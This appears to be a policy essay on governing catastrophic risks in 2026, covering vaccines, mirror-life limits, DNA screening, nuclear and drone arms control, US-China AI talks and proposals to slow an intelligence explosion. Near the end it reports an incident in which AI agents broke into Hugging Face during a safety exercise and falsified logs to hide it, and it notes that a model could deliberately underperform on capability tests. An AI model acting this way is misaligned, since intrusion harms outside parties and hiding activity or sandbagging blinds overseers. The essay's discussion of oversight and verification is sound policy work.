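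In 2021, the G7 countries backed a plan to have vaccines ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, and governments would keep trial sites and factories ready. Nobody has yet produced a vaccine for a new pandemic virus that quickly. Political support for vaccine development can also change. In 2025, the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects.

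Vaccinating everyone also takes a long time after a vaccine is authorised. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage. A government can avoid that wait by stockpiling vaccine against a threat it already knows about. The United States, for example, says it has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but that stockpile would not protect against an unrelated virus.

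New drugs go through similar trials. A drug that worked against many viruses could be stored in advance, but viruses differ so much in how they copy themselves that most existing antivirals treat only a few diseases.

Cleaner air would make even a 100-day vaccine much more useful. In the earlier example, with five days between rounds, the unprotected outbreak would peak in a country the size of the United States after about 80 days, before the vaccine was ready. With cleaner air alone, the round ending on day 100 would bring about 170,000 new cases. Most people would still be uninfected and could benefit from the vaccine.

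### Limits on mirror-life research

In 2024, Adamala and colleagues advised scientists not to create mirror bacteria and asked funders not to support work with that aim. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. At a 2025 meeting marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on early limits for genetic engineering, many participants endorsed a statement against creating mirror life. That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

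Few scientists defend making mirror bacteria now. They disagree mostly about how much to restrict the research that could lead to them. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and they can't reproduce or infect anyone. Adamala and colleagues want research on them to continue. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes large mirror molecules, objected in *Nature* in 2025 to treating his field as though it were about to create mirror organisms. He thinks mirror bacteria are still far out of reach and that broad restrictions could block useful work.

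Machinery that made mirror proteins cheaply for drug companies would also remove an obstacle to making a mirror cell. If regulators restrict only the finished organism, other people may be able to complete the last steps quickly. If they restrict much earlier steps, they give up medicines to prevent something that may be decades away. A reasonable compromise would be to leave small molecules unrestricted and require outside review before anyone builds machinery that could also help make a mirror cell. The review would be a modest burden while very few laboratories are capable of the work.

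As of 2026, these limits seem to depend mainly on scientists' and funders' decisions. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but not peaceful research that might create them.

Governments accept that some biological research is too dangerous to do. In an article quoted by Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the head of the National Institutes of Health wrote that a July 2026 White House policy on high-risk research rests partly on that principle. His example was dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. A similar rule for mirror bacteria would be easier to defend than most such rules, because it would end no existing treatment and close hardly any laboratories.

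### Broad defences and narrow controls

Physical defences can work against a pathogen that nobody has identified. A filter catches particles whatever they contain, and mirror-image DNA absorbs ordinary ultraviolet light as strongly as natural DNA. Respirators and ultraviolet lamps should therefore help against airborne mirror bacteria, even if vaccines and the immune system don't. But they wouldn't stop a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

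Even people who doubt that AI will help anyone build a weapon have good reason to fund these defences, which also protect against natural pandemics. Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has roughly a 2% chance of happening in any year. If such a pandemic costs $10 trillion, the expected loss is $200 billion a year, and defences that reduced that loss by a tenth would be worth $20 billion a year.

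Access controls are much cheaper and could be in place sooner. IFP presents DNA screening as a stopgap until vaccines and protective equipment are ready.

The main objection to such controls is that they burden thousands of honest researchers to stop a few attackers, who may not exist. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supports the new US screening policy, expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers, Wang reports. Badly designed controls could also delay work on vaccines, weakening the defences they were meant to allow time to develop.

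The burden of DNA screening looks small enough to accept. The Senate bill would give established universities a faster review and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. A national rule would also be easier to follow than separate state rules. California has been considering its own bill, and The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that differing state rules would be difficult to administer.

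Filters on AI models make most sense for detailed help with the few pathogens that could cause a pandemic, with quick exemptions for people who study those pathogens. They are harder to justify for routine biology questions, because many more people ask these and the answers are often in textbooks. Even for pandemic pathogens, the spread of open-weight models limits how long filters can delay a determined attacker.

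Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks DNA screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends layered defences. If controls halved the chance of an attack and cleaner air and respirators halved the deaths it caused, expected deaths would fall by three-quarters.

A government that couldn't afford everything at once should probably make DNA screening mandatory first, since the rules are nearly written and screening costs little. It could store reusable respirators for essential workers at the same time. It would also make sense to fund large trials of far-ultraviolet lamps in care homes and schools, measuring their effect on infections, before buying the lamps more widely. A country that waits for an outbreak to learn whether the lamps work will have no time to make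 them.

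## Agreements between states and a slower pace

A country can screen DNA orders or clean its indoor air on its own, but it can't limit a rival's drones, warheads or missile shield without an agreement. Similarly, a company that slows its own AI research can't make its competitors slow down.

### What an arms control agreement needs

An arms control agreement needs a clear line between what it allows and what it forbids, a way for each side to check on the other, and a reason for both to comply. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had all of these for its first nine years. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, set out how to count them, and let inspectors make up to 18 visits a year. Each government accepted the limit because it wanted the other to be limited too. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended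 its participation in 2023.

Suppose a secret violation is worth *g* to a government if nobody discovers it, exposure would cost it *l*, and inspectors have a chance *q* of discovering it. Honesty pays if

q > g / (g + l)

If a state would lose four times as much from being caught violating an agreement as it would gain from getting away with it, inspectors need only a 20% chance of catching it to deter the violation. If new technology makes the same violation ten times as valuable and the loss from being caught stays the same, they need a 71% chance.

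### Autonomous drones

A drone with a human pilot and a drone that chooses its own targets can be the same machine running different software. Inspectors could count the drones in a factory, but an army could make them autonomous with a software update after the inspectors left. A limit on the number of small armed drones would be easier to check than a ban on autonomy, though factories that make civilian drones could quickly switch to armed ones.

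Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. About 100 of them wanted binding rules soon, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," as quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots, no firm commitment* (2026).

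The previous review conference ended in much the same way, leaving its members to "elaborate" possible measures. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations on a treaty.

Human Rights Watch suggested negotiating outside the convention, as supporters of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions had done. This would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025, five members that border Russia announced they would leave it. A drone treaty made the same way would mostly bind countries that weren't building the largest drone forces. It might still make autonomous weapons less acceptable, and the Jamaica Gleaner reports that armies haven't yet deployed them widely.

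### Nuclear limits after New START

Nuclear arsenals are better suited to arms control than drones because satellites can photograph missile silos and bomber bases, though counting the warheads on a missile requires inspectors on site. But no treaty has limited the American and Russian arsenals since New START expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while they negotiated a replacement. His administration wants a new agreement that includes China, but no negotiations had begun by December.

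Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that the declaration wouldn't force anyone to comply.

China has less reason to accept limits. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. A treaty that froze all three arsenals would leave China with about an eighth as many warheads as either of the others. A treaty that allowed each country 1,000 would let China build about 400 more while the others dismantled some 4,000 each, and the United States would face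 two rivals with a combined 2,000 warheads. Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, adds that the three governments would first have to decide what to negotiate.

The Arms Control Association proposes that these three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Countries could verify much of the freeze by satellite, but not the promise about warheads. A freeze would be most valuable before an industrial explosion, because it would stop arsenals from growing along with factories.

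A limit on warheads could be dangerous without a limit on missile defence. A shield that could stop 50 warheads would matter little against an enemy with 1,550, but it would matter a great deal against one with 60. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972 and signed a treaty restricting their missile defences, but the United States left it in 2002.

The Cold War gives some hope that a symbolic declaration can lead to a treaty. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same statement about nuclear war in 1985, and treaties in 1987 and 1991 then eliminated or reduced whole classes of missiles. But according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, their 1986 talks on much deeper cuts broke down over Reagan's proposed missile shield. Golden Dome could be a similar obstacle now.

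### Research on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it forbids by purpose. A country may keep dangerous microbes for vaccine research but not for weapons, so an inspector would have to judge what scientists intend. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention has 189 members but no independent body to check on them. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections.

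Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent four years discussing how to strengthen it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after a session in August, members had only five days left to negotiate before a review conference in 2027. They had made progress on creating a body to report each year on new science, but still disagreed about when a country may refuse to export biological materials and technology.

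AI would make checking even harder, because much weapons research could happen on the same computers as medical research. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on the subject "disconnected from reality". That seems fair for an agreement to monitor every government's biological research, but narrower agreements look more realistic. DNA screening abroad, for example, protects every country and is fairly easy to audit. Terrorists threaten both China and the United States, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that talks with China could cover the spread of biological and cyber weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

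### Why fast change strains treaties, and how AI might help

Governments took nearly two years to negotiate New START and bring it into force. If technology advanced ten times as fast, almost two decades' worth of inventions would appear in that time. A treaty could also fail to cover weapons that didn't fit its categories, as New START failed to cover Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo. Broad definitions, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, stay useful for longer. The proposed scientific body would help keep the convention up to date, though at ten times the ordinary speed each annual report would have to cover a decade of progress.

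Inspectors would also have less time. Suppose a cheater needs three years to turn a violation into a military advantage, inspectors need one year to discover it, and the other side needs another year to respond, which leaves a year to spare. If the cheater works ten times as fast, it gains the advantage in less than four months, before inspectors discover the violation. Weapons that depend on factories or enriched uranium would take longer, so limits on warheads should hold up better than limits on software or pathogens.

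MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help governments reach agreements and keep them. A government that reveals its minimum terms weakens its position in a negotiation, but AI delegates could exchange their governments' secrets, agree on terms, report only the final deal and delete the rest. The AI inspectors that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest would protect secrets in a similar way.

Each government would have to trust the system, though. The country being inspected might feed it false data, and the country that made it might have built in a hidden way to send secrets home. Rivals could build the system together from parts both had checked, but they would need to start long before they used it.

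Better knowledge of how AI systems behave would help too. The paper argues that outsiders could better judge how threatening a country's models were if they could verify that the models followed a published specification. But nobody can yet reliably verify how a model will behave in a crisis that its developers never tested for.

### Sharing power before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the United States and China each promise that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. This bargain depends on both countries being risk-averse enough to prefer a guaranteed 20% share to a 20% chance of getting everything.

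The table shows how much risk aversion matters by giving the guaranteed share that a government would value as much as the gamble. If that share is below 20%, the government prefers the guaranteed 20%.

| How the government values resources | If the loser gets nothing | If the loser keeps 1% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their amount | 20% | 20.8% |
| By their square root | 4% | 7.8% |
| With a risk-aversion index of 1.4 | Any share beats the gamble | 1.6% |

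On this index, zero means no aversion to risk, and a square-root utility function scores 0.5. US federal guidelines use 1.4 for cost-benefit analysis. That figure describes how people value their own income, and leaders may value power differently. A government that wanted to spread its ideology as widely as possible might value the last fifth of the world's resources almost as much as the first.

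Confidence can also prevent a bargain. Suppose two countries each think they have a 60% chance of winning, and the loser would get nothing. If both value resources in proportion to the amount, each will want at least 60%, so no division can satisfy them. If the value they place on resources instead grows with the square root of the amount, each would accept 36%. An equal split would then satisfy both, as long as neither was more than about 71% sure of winning. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both governments may therefore overestimate their chances.

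Racing could also destroy some of what the countries are competing for. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a smaller share of a safely managed future may be worth more than a larger share of a dangerous one. If a race between two countries had a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe that left nothing, and one country had a 60% chance of winning everything otherwise, that country would get 42% on average. Both countries would then do better with an equal split, even if neither was averse to risk.

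The larger problem is that the winner would no longer have a reason to keep its promise to share. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect even a country far behind in AI, the loser could resist some of the worst breaches of the agreement. But the promise would then be most credible when the loser's weapons already protect it and it needs the promise least, and a missile shield could remove that protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, which would give several governments some influence over the leader but do little for China. Most governments are probably risk-averse enough to accept a bargain, but nobody has shown how to make the promise binding.

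A similar bargain within one country looks more achievable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually all Americans might agree now that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. The United States already has courts and elections that could enforce such a rule, though the people who gained most from AI would have a growing incentive to weaken those institutions.

### Ways to slow an intelligence explosion

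MacAskill and Moorhouse would like to slow an intelligence explosion without banning superintelligence. One way would be for a leading country or company to use part of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when it fully automates AI research, and its progress then becomes ten times as fast. It could spend four months testing its systems first and still start two months before its rival. In those two months it would make as much progress as in 20 months at today's pace, compared with five years of progress if it had used the full six months.

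Using a lead to slow down works only if the leader knows the size of its lead, protects its models from theft and chooses to be careful. A lead big enough to allow this may also frighten a rival into acting first (see "Why states or small groups might use such weapons"). American restrictions on selling AI chips to China help protect the American lead, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new restrictions were threatening to strain relations between the two countries in November.

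Governments could instead require tests. Chan and 21 colleagues, who warned of an intelligence explosion in September 2026, recommend safety requirements for continued development as well as for release. Tests required only before release could come too late, because an intelligence explosion might happen inside a company before it released anything. A company that worked at ten times today's speed but had to stop for three months of tests after each month of research would average only two and a half times today's speed. But the tests would have to improve along with the models, and the best models have already outgrown some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

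Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Ten years of AI progress at today's pace would take five years at twice that pace, and one year at ten times that pace.

A regulator would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't manipulate, for instance by making a model deliberately do badly on tests. Computing power is easier to measure because large data centres use so much electricity, but better software can improve AI without new chips. One solution would be to limit the computing power that companies use for research experiments, which would also slow improvements to software. Inspectors would then have to distinguish experiments from work for customers.

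Another proposal is to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that its peak is lower. The world would then have fewer chips when AI becomes able to do AI research, so it could run fewer AI researchers. Computing power for running AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so starting three years earlier would mean about 16 times fewer AI researchers, assuming each needed the same amount of computing power. With the paper's allowance for duplicated work, their research would be about eight times slower at first, which would give people more time to notice and respond.

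Starting earlier would also bring the danger forward, leaving governments three fewer years to install defences and alignment researchers three fewer years to work. The peak might not stay low either, since companies would keep building chips. It would also be hard to speed up the first part of AI progress without encouraging companies to rush the rest. The option may be disappearing anyway, because AI companies are already automating much of their research. The case for starting earlier therefore seems weak unless a government is confident that it can control what follows.

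### Proposals and government positions in 2026

Chan and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside the leading AI companies. The companies would have to report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their systems are improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions about research. Governments would monitor the riskiest experiments and develop the means to shut them down.

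Reporting should come first. A government that relied on companies' self-assessments, such as Anthropic's, would learn of an intelligence explosion from the companies causing it. Auditors could check the companies' figures without slowing research much. The power to stop experiments would need more safeguards, because a government could use it to help a favoured company.

The 22 authors also want companies to automate AI research only in secure facilities, which could mean cutting the facilities off from outside networks. This could help prevent incidents like one in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Finally, they want emergency plans for AI-driven biological and cyber incidents, mass unemployment, international instability and loss of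 control over AI.

In an essay published the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators based inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators without waiting for others, but it may lose customers to competitors if it alone slows down. Companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law, so they would probably need a government's approval.

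The United States and China have begun talks about AI. At the White House in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

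A warning channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it wouldn't slow AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

According to Bessent, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency was vaguer, reporting that Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Two days later, the talks in Geneva ended without the binding rules that the United States had opposed. The Shenzhen agreement is compatible with that opposition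 if "major" excludes ordinary drone strikes, but it would then do little to limit drone swarms.

On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Korea Times reports that he also said he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, but in September he had been reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This position leaves room for an incident channel but not for a limit on the pace of AI development. China has been friendlier to international rules and wants the United Nations to have a central role, though it also has less to lose from slower progress because it is trying to catch up. A binding agreement to slow AI looks unlikely while Trump is president.

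### Delayed defences and countries that don't comply

Slowing AI could also delay defences that it might invent, which could prolong exposure to weapons that attackers already have (see "Whether defences keep up and whether speed raises total risk"). How much harm this does depends on what the slowdown covers. A limit on more capable models would still let people use existing ones to check DNA orders or repair software, and factories could keep making respirators. If a defence mainly needs manufacturing and installation, a year of slower AI progress would delay it very little and give people another year to put it in place. A slowdown would do more harm where nobody has yet found a defence that works.

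Cyber defence is the hardest case, because attackers could keep using stolen or open-weight models while defenders waited for better ones. A sensible slowdown would let vetted defenders use the most capable models available.

Countries that refused to take part in a slowdown could also benefit from it. How far a group of countries could safely slow down depends on its share of the world's AI research effort. Suppose its members have 80% and a country outside the group has 20%. With the paper's value of 0.75 for λ, four times as much effort produces about 2.8 times as much progress. The group could therefore slow to about 35% of its full speed before the outsider matched its pace. If each side had half of the effort, neither could slow down without the other gaining on it.

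The real margin would be smaller if the outsider could copy or steal the group's discoveries, and larger if the group controlled the supply of advanced chips. Either way, a slowdown would achieve little unless both the United States and China took part, and each has reason to doubt that the other would comply.

Verification is the most useful thing to work on before governments agree to slow down. Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in advance, and governments could test them on their own companies without committing to a slowdown. Rival governments would need time to examine the equipment and train inspectors. If they waited until an intelligence explosion had begun, they might have only a few months to do this.
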